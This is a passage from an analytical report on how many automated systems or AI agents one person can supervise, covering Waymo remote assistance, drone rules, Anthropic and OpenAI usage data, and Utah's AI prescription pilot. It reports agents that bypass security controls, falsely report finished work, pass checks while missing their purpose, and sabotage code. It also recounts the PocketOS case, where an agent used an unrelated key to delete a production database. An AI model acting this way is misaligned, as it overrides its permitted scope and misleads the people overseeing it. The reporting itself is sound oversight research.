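These controls are stricter in some ways than Medicare's conditions for anesthesiologists, which include no test of how well a physician directs other people's cases. But Waymo can decertify an assistant only for mistakes that somebody notices, and a sample will miss most rare ones. It also judges assistants partly by speed, which could encourage them to answer before looking carefully. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the program and confirmed it followed an industry guide to remote assistance. The audit is useful evidence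 about Waymo's procedures, but Waymo has not published how often its assistants are wrong.

Tesla also audits requests at random and takes operators off duty for coaching if they lack knowledge. May Mobility turns poorly handled requests into simulations for training. May Mobility's assistants work shifts of under eight hours, with a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, while Aurora's work 12-hour shifts. Neither company gives evidence that its schedule keeps people alert.

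Zoox tracks how busy its assistants are in real time and can directly adjust its ratio of robotaxis to assistants. If the assistants are stretched, it can offer fewer robotaxis, call in more assistants or transfer requests to another center. A company that can't find another assistant at short notice can still take cars off the road. But cars already carrying passengers need somewhere safe to finish their trips, so removing cars works better for a gradual rise in requests than for a sudden one.

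### A wrong answer about a school bus

On January 12, 2026, an assistant's answer made a Waymo car less safe. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. Shortly before 8 a.m., a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other cars then drove past the bus.

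A Waymo car sent an assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went past before the assistant replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody crashed, but a driver waiting behind the Waymo car followed it past the bus.

Every company told Markey that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office says this case casts doubt on that claim, and it does. The case also helps show which mistakes the safeguard is likely to catch. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, but it is much harder for it to reject the answer to a question it sent because it was uncertain. Although Waymo describes the reply as advice, sending the question left the decision to the assistant.

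Markey's office asks whether the assistant had an American driver's license and whether a slow connection was to blame. Neither seems a likely explanation. The assistant was in Michigan, and the licensing concern is about Waymo's staff in the Philippines. A fraction of a second's delay should not matter when a bus is standing still with its stop arms out. The assistant may have misread the scene, perhaps because four cars had already driven past. The NTSB had not determined the cause when it published its account.

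In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles to try to fix their behavior around school buses. Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another case on March 25. It is unclear how many of these cases involved an assistant.

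One wrong answer can't show how reliable human assistants are. If they answer a million questions a week and get one in 10,000 wrong, they give 100 wrong answers. Whether that is tolerable depends on the questions. Waiting unnecessarily behind a parked bus wastes a minute, while passing one that is loading could kill a child. It would therefore make sense for the vehicle to wait if one person says the bus is loading, but to ask a second person to confirm if the first says it isn't.

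### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send an assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go.

Unlike the requests Waymo described to Markey, these were in effect requests for approval. Waymo (2026) explains in a filing to California's utilities regulator that the cars wait at such a signal until an assistant deals with the request. A long queue may do little harm when cars can go on without an answer, but here it left cars standing at intersections.

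Some traffic lights were out by noon, but Waymo's cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began returning cars to depots because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose well above their usual volume and replies slowed. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m. and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back to depots. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), so most crossings evidently went well.

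Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, so some cars must have stopped more than once. City officials and the press often say that about 1,500 cars stalled, which is probably a misreading of the number of stops. Waymo says that not all of these stops happened at dark signals and that some may have been due to ordinary traffic. In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. The rest are consistent with a count by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, of at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve.

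SFCTA found that at least three of this smaller number of cars still got in the way of emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. The surge also slowed Waymo's hotline for emergency crews. Responders who called driverless-car companies reportedly waited up to 53 minutes, according to the Office of Senator Dave Cortese's *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*.

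A single wave of requests can't easily explain delays that long. If all 829 cars had asked for help at the same moment and 70 assistants had spent 30 seconds on each request, the last car would have had its answer in about 6 minutes. More likely, the cars asked again at the next dark signal, each request took longer in heavy traffic, and only some assistants had the right certificate. The assistants also had to help the rest of Waymo's fleet. Stanford CIS adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which assistants freed them could matter. Assistants who treat each car as a separate case may not notice this.

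In Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, called the incident an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's account supports this, since the company said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution during early deployment and was still adjusting them to its larger fleet. A rule that causes almost no trouble with 50 cars can stop a fleet of thousands if one event triggers it in every car at once. Waymo had noticed the outage hours before the surge, but the requests gave little warning before there were more than its staff could handle.

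Waymo has since made two changes. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now sets off an internal alert, so managers can act sooner. The company can also mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives every car there the reason the lights are off and reduces the number of requests. In effect, one human decision replaces hundreds of confirmations. This loosens the delegation boundary in an emergency, which may be right if the cars handle dark signals as well as Waymo says, but otherwise a mistake will affect every car in the region.

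At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how many cars it has per remote operator, although two weeks earlier it had published its fleet size and the number of assistants on duty. It also declined to say when it would have enough capacity to respond faster. Missy Cummings, who ran several of the drone experiments, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the San Francisco outage showed the need to regulate remote assistance.

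### A robotaxi ratio that California dropped

California came close to setting a supervision ratio by law. An early version of Senate Bill 1246 would have required one remote assistant or remote driver for every three driverless taxis. Amendments relaxed this to one for every five, according to a legislative analysis, and that ratio was still in the bill when the Assembly Transportation Committee analyzed it in June 2026.

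A ratio of one to five would require 600 people on duty for a fleet of 3,000, more than eight times as many as Waymo had in February. They would have answered the December surge much faster, but on a normal day most might have had almost nothing to do. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objects that the ratio ignored how often cars request assistance and treated assistants the same as remote drivers. Both points are sound, though the foundation opposed the bill more broadly. A fixed ratio also gives a company little reason to build cars that need less help, since halving the requests would not change the number of staff required. The foundation's objection would be stronger if the companies published their request rates.

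The bill became law on September 30, 2026, and takes effect in July 2028. The official summary reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026) mentions no staffing ratio. Companies must have enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. On its face, this requires connections rather than people, so a company could comply and still have too few assistants to answer. The law also requires companies to send technicians immediately after a crash or a request from emergency crews, to tell cities where their cars are during a fleetwide failure, and to report response times every quarter.

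Another California law already limits waiting time. Since July 2026, companies have had to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, according to a separate California Legislature analysis. The person who answers must be aware of all the company's cars on the road, which is closer to continuous monitoring than Waymo's request system. A time limit lets each company choose its own ratio but still applies during a surge, when a ratio that looks generous on an average day may be inadequate. The law covers only calls from emergency crews, so it doesn't limit how long a car stopped at a dark traffic signal can wait for help.

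### One pilot, many drones

Under Part 107, the US regulation for most commercial drones, a person may pilot only one drone at a time without a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The pilot must also keep the drone in sight, and DroneXL (2026) reports that the FAA grants exceptions to this rule for one mission at a time.

The FAA's proposed Part 108 regulation for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight would replace the individual pilot with two roles. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* describes these as an operations supervisor, who oversees safety across the company, and flight coordinators, who monitor individual flights. Each coordinator could oversee several drones at once, according to AirData, which sells software to drone operators.

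Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* says that the FAA would evaluate plans to fly multiple drones case by case, and that a company with a larger fleet might need a certificate with stricter requirements instead of a simple permit. The proposal does not seem to replace the one-to-one ratio with another universal one, so the ratio can depend on the aircraft, the software and the people on the ground. However, the public will have no ratio to check unless the FAA publishes what it approves.

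Part 108 would also make the company, rather than the individual pilot, responsible for compliance. The company would train its own staff, and the FAA would audit the training program instead of testing each person. This makes sense when the employer decides how many drones each coordinator watches. Even a well-trained coordinator may miss a warning when watching too many drones, and holding only the coordinator responsible would let the employer keep the same ratio.

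The FAA sent its final Part 108 rule for White House review on July 10, 2026 (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The rule's contents were not public then, so the final limits may differ from the proposal.

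## Field studies of people supervising AI agents

People who run AI agents mostly decide for themselves how many to run and how closely to watch them. Anthropic and OpenAI, which both sell coding agents, have published records of how their customers and employees do this, and researchers at Microsoft and Georgia Tech have collected users' complaints. These sources cover far more real work than the 20-minute experiments with developers. But because people chose their own tasks and how many agents to run, just as veterans' hospitals chose which patients to send to nurse practitioners, the records are better evidence of what people do than of what is safe.

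### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Some came from Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions. The rest came from software that customers had built on Anthropic's models, where Anthropic could see only single actions, such as running a command or sending an email.

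At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them turned off all approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks something or gets interrupted.)

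Anthropic suggests that people move from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the rise in interruptions doesn't show that experienced users watch closely. Someone who approves every step can refuse a bad one before it starts. With approvals off, interrupting is the main way left to stop the agent, so interruptions could rise even if people pay less attention than before.

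The reasons for interrupting are also mixed. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others came from users who already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they interrupt to supply context or a correction in about 3% of turns (32% of the 9% they interrupt). Anthropic did not measure how many turns needed context or a correction, so it is unclear whether that is enough.

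Experience may not explain the whole change either. The figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, five months before Anthropic published them. Anyone with 750 sessions had therefore averaged about five a day, and people who use the agent that often may have trusted it more from the start. Following the same users from their first session to their 750th would separate the two explanations.

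The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Turn length affects fan-out. A person who needs 30 seconds to read and answer each reply can keep only 2.5 agents busy if the agents work for 45 seconds at a time. If the agents work for 45 minutes at a time and each result takes 10 minutes to review, the same person can keep 5.5 busy.

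Anthropic concludes that its models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It relies partly on an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. This is weak support for loosening a delegation boundary, because a supervisor who expects half of such tasks to fail has good reason to check in sooner. Anthropic also cautions that METR's estimate is not directly comparable with its own measure of the autonomy people give the models. Anthropic's internal records are more persuasive. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

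### When the agent stops itself

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. This is encouraging for anyone who relies on agents to escalate, although Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to clarify a vague request (13%), to get a password or some other form of access (12%), and to get approval (11%).

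A manager could prevent most of that last group of questions by giving each agent, in advance, only the access its task requires. An agent fixing a web page may need the password for the test site, but not one that also opens the customer database. Giving every agent broad access would eliminate the whole group and let agents work longer without help, but each agent could also do more damage.

Among Anthropic's API customers (those who had built their own software), 73% of actions appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If the 0.8% rate held for the earlier group of agents that takes 5,000 actions a day, about 40 a day would be irreversible. At five minutes each, one person could review all 40 in less than half a workday.

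The 0.8% figure is Claude's estimate, based on classifying nearly a million actions one at a time. This method can miss damage that builds up over many actions. If an agent makes 300 small edits to a price list, each one is easy to undo, but customers may have placed orders before anyone notices the pattern.

Humans were involved in 67% of actions on complex work, compared with 87% on the simplest. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. If so, people drop step-by-step approval first on the tasks where mistakes are hardest to spot.

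### Approval fatigue

Claude Code's frequent approval requests led to approval fatigue among users, as engineers explain in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. This fatigue is related to automation complacency, but it arises at a checkpoint added specifically to make a person review the agent's actions.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic takes this as a sign that review can become habitual, but acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

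The approval rate can't show whether people are reading the requests. If 3 requests in every 100 are bad and a careful user refuses all three, that user approves 97%. If 10 in every 100 are bad and a tired user notices and refuses only three of them, that user also approves 97% but lets seven bad actions through.

An employer could tell the two apart by planting some requests that people ought to refuse and counting how many they approve. The earlier study in which 94% of developers missed a coding agent's sabotage suggests the count could be high, though deliberate sabotage may be harder to spot than an ordinary risky command.

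Approval fatigue also limits supervision ratios, and a time budget doesn't account for it. If 3% of the 200 hourly requests in the earlier ten-agent example are bad, the engineer has to find six bad requests among 194 good ones every hour. Removing the approval requirement for harmless commands would help more than asking the engineer to concentrate, because the engineer might then have to find the six bad requests among only 20 others.

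Anthropic's remedy is auto mode, which lets Claude continue without asking a person to approve each action. It is now the default on the company's Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, so the February figures on how many people turned approvals off date from when the product worked differently.

Anthropic reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. That may well be true, but manual review is an easy standard to beat if people approve nearly everything out of habit. Anthropic also has a financial interest in this result, because it earns money when agents run for longer. It reports about 25% more pull requests among business customers who use auto mode, but this may partly reflect who chose to switch, since teams that already ship a lot of code have more reason to want fewer interruptions.

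More pull requests also mean more code to review before it goes live. If the number of reviewers stays the same, some of the fatigue will shift from approving permission prompts to reviewing code. An employer who turns on auto mode should therefore check whether reviews have become shorter.

### Whether supervisors lose the skill to check

An engineer who stops writing code may also become worse at judging it. The evidence for this in Anthropic's studies is mainly engineers' own fears. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* reports that the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and interviewed 53 people in August 2025, and some worried about losing skills. Anthropic adds that junior colleagues were bringing some engineers questions less often. Nobody tested whether the engineers had become worse at finding mistakes.

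In a separate analysis of about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people, Anthropic found that sessions were more likely to succeed when the person knew more about the subject, but the gap between intermediate and expert users was modest. This suggests that a supervisor needs working knowledge of the subject more than mastery of it. However, a session counted as a success can still contain a fault that only an expert would have caught.

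### Six hours of agent work for every human hour

In October 2026, Anthropic published *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of its own workforce based on employment records, usage logs, calendars, staff surveys and interviews with 17 employees. By August, agents that employees had started themselves were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. In the research organization, the figure was 19 hours, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), a detailed Korean summary.

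The six-to-one figure compares agent hours with human hours, so it doesn't measure how many agents each person supervises. The study counts 40 human hours a week per employee and includes the hours of every subagent (an agent that another agent starts). An engineer who talks to one orchestrator with five subagents, all running for 40 hours, would therefore count as six to one while following a single conversation. The agent hours can also include overnight work that nobody supervises.

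Anthropic employees' sessions spent about 80% of their time waiting for a person, and Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck. In the earlier queue example, where agents work for 18 minutes and then need 2 minutes of help, each agent would work only 20% of the time if one person supervised 45 of them. Few employees are likely to have that many agents, so queueing for a busy supervisor probably doesn't explain all of the waiting. A session also waits while its user is in a meeting or has forgotten about it, and in the drone experiment most waiting occurred because operators hadn't noticed that a drone needed them.

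Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. It may not matter, because an idle agent costs little. A long wait is more worrying when the agent has found something urgent, and agents are bad at signaling urgency. One engineer compared them to children who sound as alarmed about an unopened juice box as about a bleeding finger. Some employees now have an agent that sorts the other agents' requests, which helps only if that agent can recognize an emergency.

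Employees also can't read everything their agents write. The estimates below, which Hochstein takes from the study, assume a reading speed of 250 words a minute.

| Department | Hours to read one person's weekly agent output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

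An engineer who set aside ten hours a week for reading would get through 2.4% of the output. Much of the rest, such as an agent's notes on a command that worked, is probably not worth reading. But someone or something must choose which 2.4% to read, and an engineer who lets the agent choose by reading only its summary has to trust that the summary isn't misleading. A marketing employee could still read everything, so a rule that works in one department may be impossible to follow in another.

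### Time spent managing agents

Wilmers and colleagues also found a rise in "meta-work", which includes writing reusable instructions for agents, planning and reviewing other agents' work, and building tools to monitor them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions. It reached 29% in the infrastructure group.

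Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which relays a Guardian story, describes the 22% as a share of employees' time and says it more than doubled in a year. The measure doesn't support the claim about time because it counts chats, which might last anywhere from a minute to an afternoon. According to Park, an automatic classifier sorted a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries by whether each was about managing agents or about the work itself.

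The 22% could also understate how much people supervise agents. An engineer who spends an hour correcting an agent's code is supervising, but the chat would probably count as coding. The increase is still good evidence that employees are building ways to manage agents in bulk, and it means some of the time agents save goes into running them. Meetings also take up 20% more of the median employee's time than a year earlier, partly because the company has grown.

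### Whether the extra code was worse

Engineers at Anthropic made 5.1 times as many commits (saved sets of code changes) in 2026 as in December 2025. If their total review time hasn't changed, they now spend about a fifth as long reviewing each commit.

Wilmers and colleagues found no sign that quality suffered, as it should have if that attention was catching many faults. They compared agent-written and handwritten code that the same person committed to the same part of the codebase in the same month. Coworkers later deleted or reversed the two kinds equally often. This is a much better comparison than one between engineers who use agents and engineers who don't, because it removes differences in skill and project difficulty.

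The comparison doesn't remove every difference, because an engineer may give the agent the routine parts of a project and write the tricky parts by hand. Equal results would then mean that agents do worse on equally hard work, just as nurse practitioners looked better than physicians because their patients were healthier. The measure also misses faults that nobody finds within 90 days, so if people read less of the code, they may also reverse less of it.

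Outside researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the motives behind the report because it appeared shortly before Anthropic was expected to sell shares to the public. Outsiders also can't reproduce the figures, because Anthropic released only totals and charts. These are reasons to be cautious about the reported gains in output, which make the product look good. The finding that employees can't keep up with their agents is somewhat easier to believe because it is less favorable to the product.

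Other companies may also differ from Anthropic, which has rebuilt its work around agents and employs many of the people who make them. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) drew on 66 interviews at 58 businesses that use Claude. Interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles around AI. A business that gives each employee ten agents without changing anyone's role is unlikely to get the same results.

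### What OpenAI's agents finish unaided

OpenAI has published two accounts of its own researchers' work. The first, *Research acceleration* (2026), described researchers using coding agents throughout the day, often several at once. Gear Live (2026) reported that by mid-August agents were doing about 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours a person worked, and that a growing share of researchers ran four or more agents at a time.

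People vary widely around this average. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found a few users seemed comfortable with many agents, while most used them "more sparingly and hesitantly". The median researcher who used coding agents spent over $600 a day on them, and the top tenth spent over $7,000. An average of 3.1 could come from nine researchers with 1.5 agents each and one with 17.5. A manager who set 3.1 as a target would be asking most of the nine to double their load, and would learn very little about whether the tenth is coping.

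The second account, which OpenAI published in November 2026, measures how often agents finish research tasks without help. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, gives the main results:

| Type of task | Finished unaided |
|---|---|
| Tasks that would take a person two to four hours | 46% |
| Monitoring the training of a model | 79% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

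The last two rows differ too much for a single ratio to work for all agents. If each task that an agent can't finish takes 30 minutes of a researcher's time, a researcher who does nothing else for eight hours could support 76 monitoring tasks, but only 21 tasks that involve code for running models.

Even so, the monitoring tasks may be more dangerous to leave unsupervised. Broken code often fails a test, but an agent that overlooks a problem in a training run may report that all is well. How often agents need help limits how many tasks a researcher can support, but the researcher also has to consider the consequences of unreported failures when deciding how closely to watch them.

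The share of tasks that agents finish rose from 23% in March to 46%. A researcher's workload comes from the tasks agents don't finish, which fell from 77 in 100 to 54. That makes room for about 43% more tasks, rather than twice as many, if each unfinished one still takes as long to sort out. It may take longer, because the remaining problems are probably harder.

Researchers also decide which tasks to give their agents. The success rate will understate the agents' progress if researchers hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, and overstate it if they learn to avoid the kinds of task that agents do badly. Task duration is a crude control for these changes, since a routine data check and a subtle bug might each take a person three hours.

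eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that in the six months before September, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An employer who counted only successes would miss this work. OpenAI's figure does not separate cases in which an agent asked for help from those in which a researcher happened to look and saw a problem.

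### Failures that users reported

A completion rate also doesn't show whether an agent stayed within its boundary. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which an agent handled a task in a way the user didn't expect or want. They counted cases such as an agent going beyond the request or reporting work it hadn't done, but excluded tasks the agent wasn't capable of doing.

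The researchers searched 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities. With help from a language model, they found 4,367 posts that described relevant failures, which they sorted into 23 types. In July and August 2026, they showed written examples to 73 experienced users. Each person rated five types, and each type had 14 to 17 raters.

| Failure | Share of failures on Reddit | Raters who had experienced it |
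|---|---|---|
| Running on without making progress | 15.4% | 11 of 17 |
| Sounding more certain than the evidence allows | 3.6% | 13 of 17 |
| Exposing private information | 2.5% | 1 of 14 |
| Passing a check while missing its purpose | 1.9% | 4 of 17 |
| Giving in to the user against the evidence | 1.4% | 15 of 17 |
| Bypassing a security control | 1.3% | 5 of 17 |

The two columns are almost unrelated across the 23 types. People post about what annoys or alarms them, and an agent that agrees too readily does neither. Asking people to recall failures also works badly. Only 36 of the 73 participants described a specific failure before they saw the examples. A manager who asks engineers what has gone wrong with their agents will therefore get a short, unrepresentative list. Asking about particular kinds of failure would work better.

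The users thought the most serious types were also the hardest to notice. They rated bypassing a security control the most serious, at an average of 4.24 out of 5. Other types they considered both serious and easy to miss included taking a consequential step without asking and reporting work that hadn't happened. In one Reddit post, an agent said it had updated 15 files, but the user later found that one was unchanged.

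These are opinions about seriousness and visibility, and people may rate a failure as serious because they doubt they would catch it. But the pattern suggests that the table's column of experiences may undercount failures that are hard to notice. If users rarely notice when an agent bypasses a security control, five out of 17 is probably too low.

Agents that failed to ask drew more than three times as many complaints as agents that asked too much (4.2% of the failures on Reddit against 1.2%). Users in the study also rated unnecessary questions as one of the least serious problems, at 1.93 out of 5. This rating is limited evidence for adding more approvals, because each user judged only one example. A single unnecessary question wastes a few seconds, so the rating doesn't reflect approval fatigue, which sets in only after hundreds of questions.

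Over the 18 months, failures to follow instructions or an agreed plan fell from 31% of complaints to 21%, while the share involving agents that stopped too early, wasted resources or ran on without progress grew. A screen that shows only which agents are active would make an agent stuck in a loop appear healthy.

Users most often proposed preventing repeat failures by changing the agent's instructions (36% of the longer-term remedies). Those who had experienced a failure favored new instructions and more checking, while those who had only imagined one were more likely to suggest restricting the agent's permissions. Mittal and colleagues see the experienced group as more pragmatic.

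Rewording the instructions is a reasonable response to an agent that writes overly long reports, but if an agent could have deleted customers' records, taking away its access is safer. Ignoring an explicit instruction was the second most common failure reported on Reddit, at 13%, so another instruction is a weak safeguard against an agent that has just ignored one. The experienced group rated their failures as less serious, but anyone who had suffered a disaster may have stopped using agents and so never joined a study of frequent users.

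## Applying scope and ratio rules to AI agents

In the field studies, people mostly set their own limits on agents and revised them after something went wrong. Utah instead set limits for an AI system in advance, much as states do for nurse practitioners. A system from the company Doctronic has been renewing prescriptions there since January 2026. State and federal law technically forbid this, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration has signaled that it won't intervene.

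### Utah's prescription pilot

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the system to renew a licensed clinician's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The system may not start a new drug or change a dose. The agreement lists 192 permitted drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, and excludes controlled substances.

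The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) adds that the list leaves out injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is not strict, because the memorandum also notes that blood tests are relevant to metformin and statins, which are on the list, and proposes requiring a blood test for patients who take the blood-pressure drug chlorthalidone.

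A patient proves their identity and sends a photograph of the pill bottle or label. The system compares it with a database of dispensed prescriptions, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. The system approves the renewal if clinical guidelines support it and otherwise sends the case to a doctor. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor at any point, and the pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI system.

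Doctors check less as the pilot goes on:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal afterwards.
3. After that, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

This resembles graded entrustment, except that the system advances after a certain number of patients rather than when someone judges it ready. The agreement lists measures, such as how often doctors agree with the system, but sets no score the system must reach.

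The first phase can also miss fairly common errors. If doctors review 250 renewals and find no dangerous ones, the true rate of dangerous renewals could still be as high as 1.2% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). After 1,250 clean reviews, the limit falls to about 0.24%.

### What doctors made of the first renewals

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate.

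The 97% figure is too high because the second doctor saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the system's score but not lower it. The 91% figure is more informative. According to slides from the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, doctors agreed with the system about as often as they agreed with each other. However, the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and the state has since begun an independent evaluation.

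Doctors thought 31% of the system's clinical escalations were overly cautious. This is the safer kind of error, but it takes up doctors' time and can delay a patient's medicine.

About three months in, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who attacked the system had found possible vulnerabilities. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had left most of the work of measuring them for later phases.

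Doctors' groups objected to the pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and called for an immediate suspension. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) refused because a doctor was still reviewing every decision. That review addresses the board's concern about the first phase, but the concern applies mostly to later phases. Fierce Healthcare reports that doctors will check only 10% of cases in the second phase, whereas the agreement requires them to check every case.

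The office tightened the scope. Its May memorandum proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and having the system ask patients on blood thinners about bleeding, new painkillers and planned surgery before each renewal. Any "yes" would go to a doctor. According to its slides, the state removed one drug and clarified the process for others.

A second company, Legion, is allowed to renew prescriptions for some psychiatric medicines. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, its system must refer the patient to a human if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. By October, Utah also had pilots with two more companies, Nolla and August AI (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

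### Rules without a ratio

Utah sets the share of renewals that doctors check, rather than how many renewals one doctor may handle. European law doesn't set a supervision ratio either. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. The article specifies a number of people only for remote biometric identification, where at least two must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

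These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2027, for AI built into regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the first date to December 2027 and the second to August 2028. On either timetable, a company has to work out for itself how many agents one person can oversee effectively.

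In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) think much of the human oversight of an AI agent should happen before it acts. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of emails an hour for the head of a research group. Approving each email would defeat the purpose of having the agent, while a periodic review of patterns might come after it had leaked something confidential. They propose that the user write down rules, values and conditions for escalation, then inspect the results and revise the rules. They say this is arguably compatible with Article 14.

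Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal reported on in September 2026, requires a model to fail a task rather than work around a rule that prevents it from finishing, and to accept being shut down. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

An incident in April 2026 shows why such a rule matters. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes a coding agent that was doing a routine task for PocketOS, a car rental platform, when a password or key didn't match. The agent looked for another key, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume, which destroyed the company's production database and its backups. Under Microsoft's draft code, the agent should have stopped and reported that it couldn't finish.

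PocketOS would have been safer still if the agent had been unable to reach that key. An employer can define an agent's permissions far more precisely than a nurse's, down to a single file or a maximum payment. But the agent can bypass those limits if it can reach a key with broader permissions.

Tomašev and colleagues ask how many agents one expert can oversee but don't propose a number. They expect it to depend on the task and on how much the employer values reliability over cost. They also warn that agents may be reluctant to challenge a bad instruction, as junior doctors sometimes are with senior ones. Escalation rules should therefore cover instructions that look wrong as well as cases that look difficult.

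### When the model changes

A hospital that has watched a resident do 50 lumbar punctures can expect the next one to go much the same way, because the same person will do it. A company that replaces the model behind its agent every few months can't assume the agent will perform as it did before, even if it keeps the same name and instructions.

Smaller changes can also make the 91% agreement rate out of date. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The additional approvals would come from cases that the system now escalates, and doctors would probably agree with those approvals less often than with the current ones.

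Tests of AI agents have the advantage of being repeatable. Before a new version of an agent deals with any customers, an employer can give it 1,000 past cases and compare its answers with the old version's, which a hospital can't do with a new resident.

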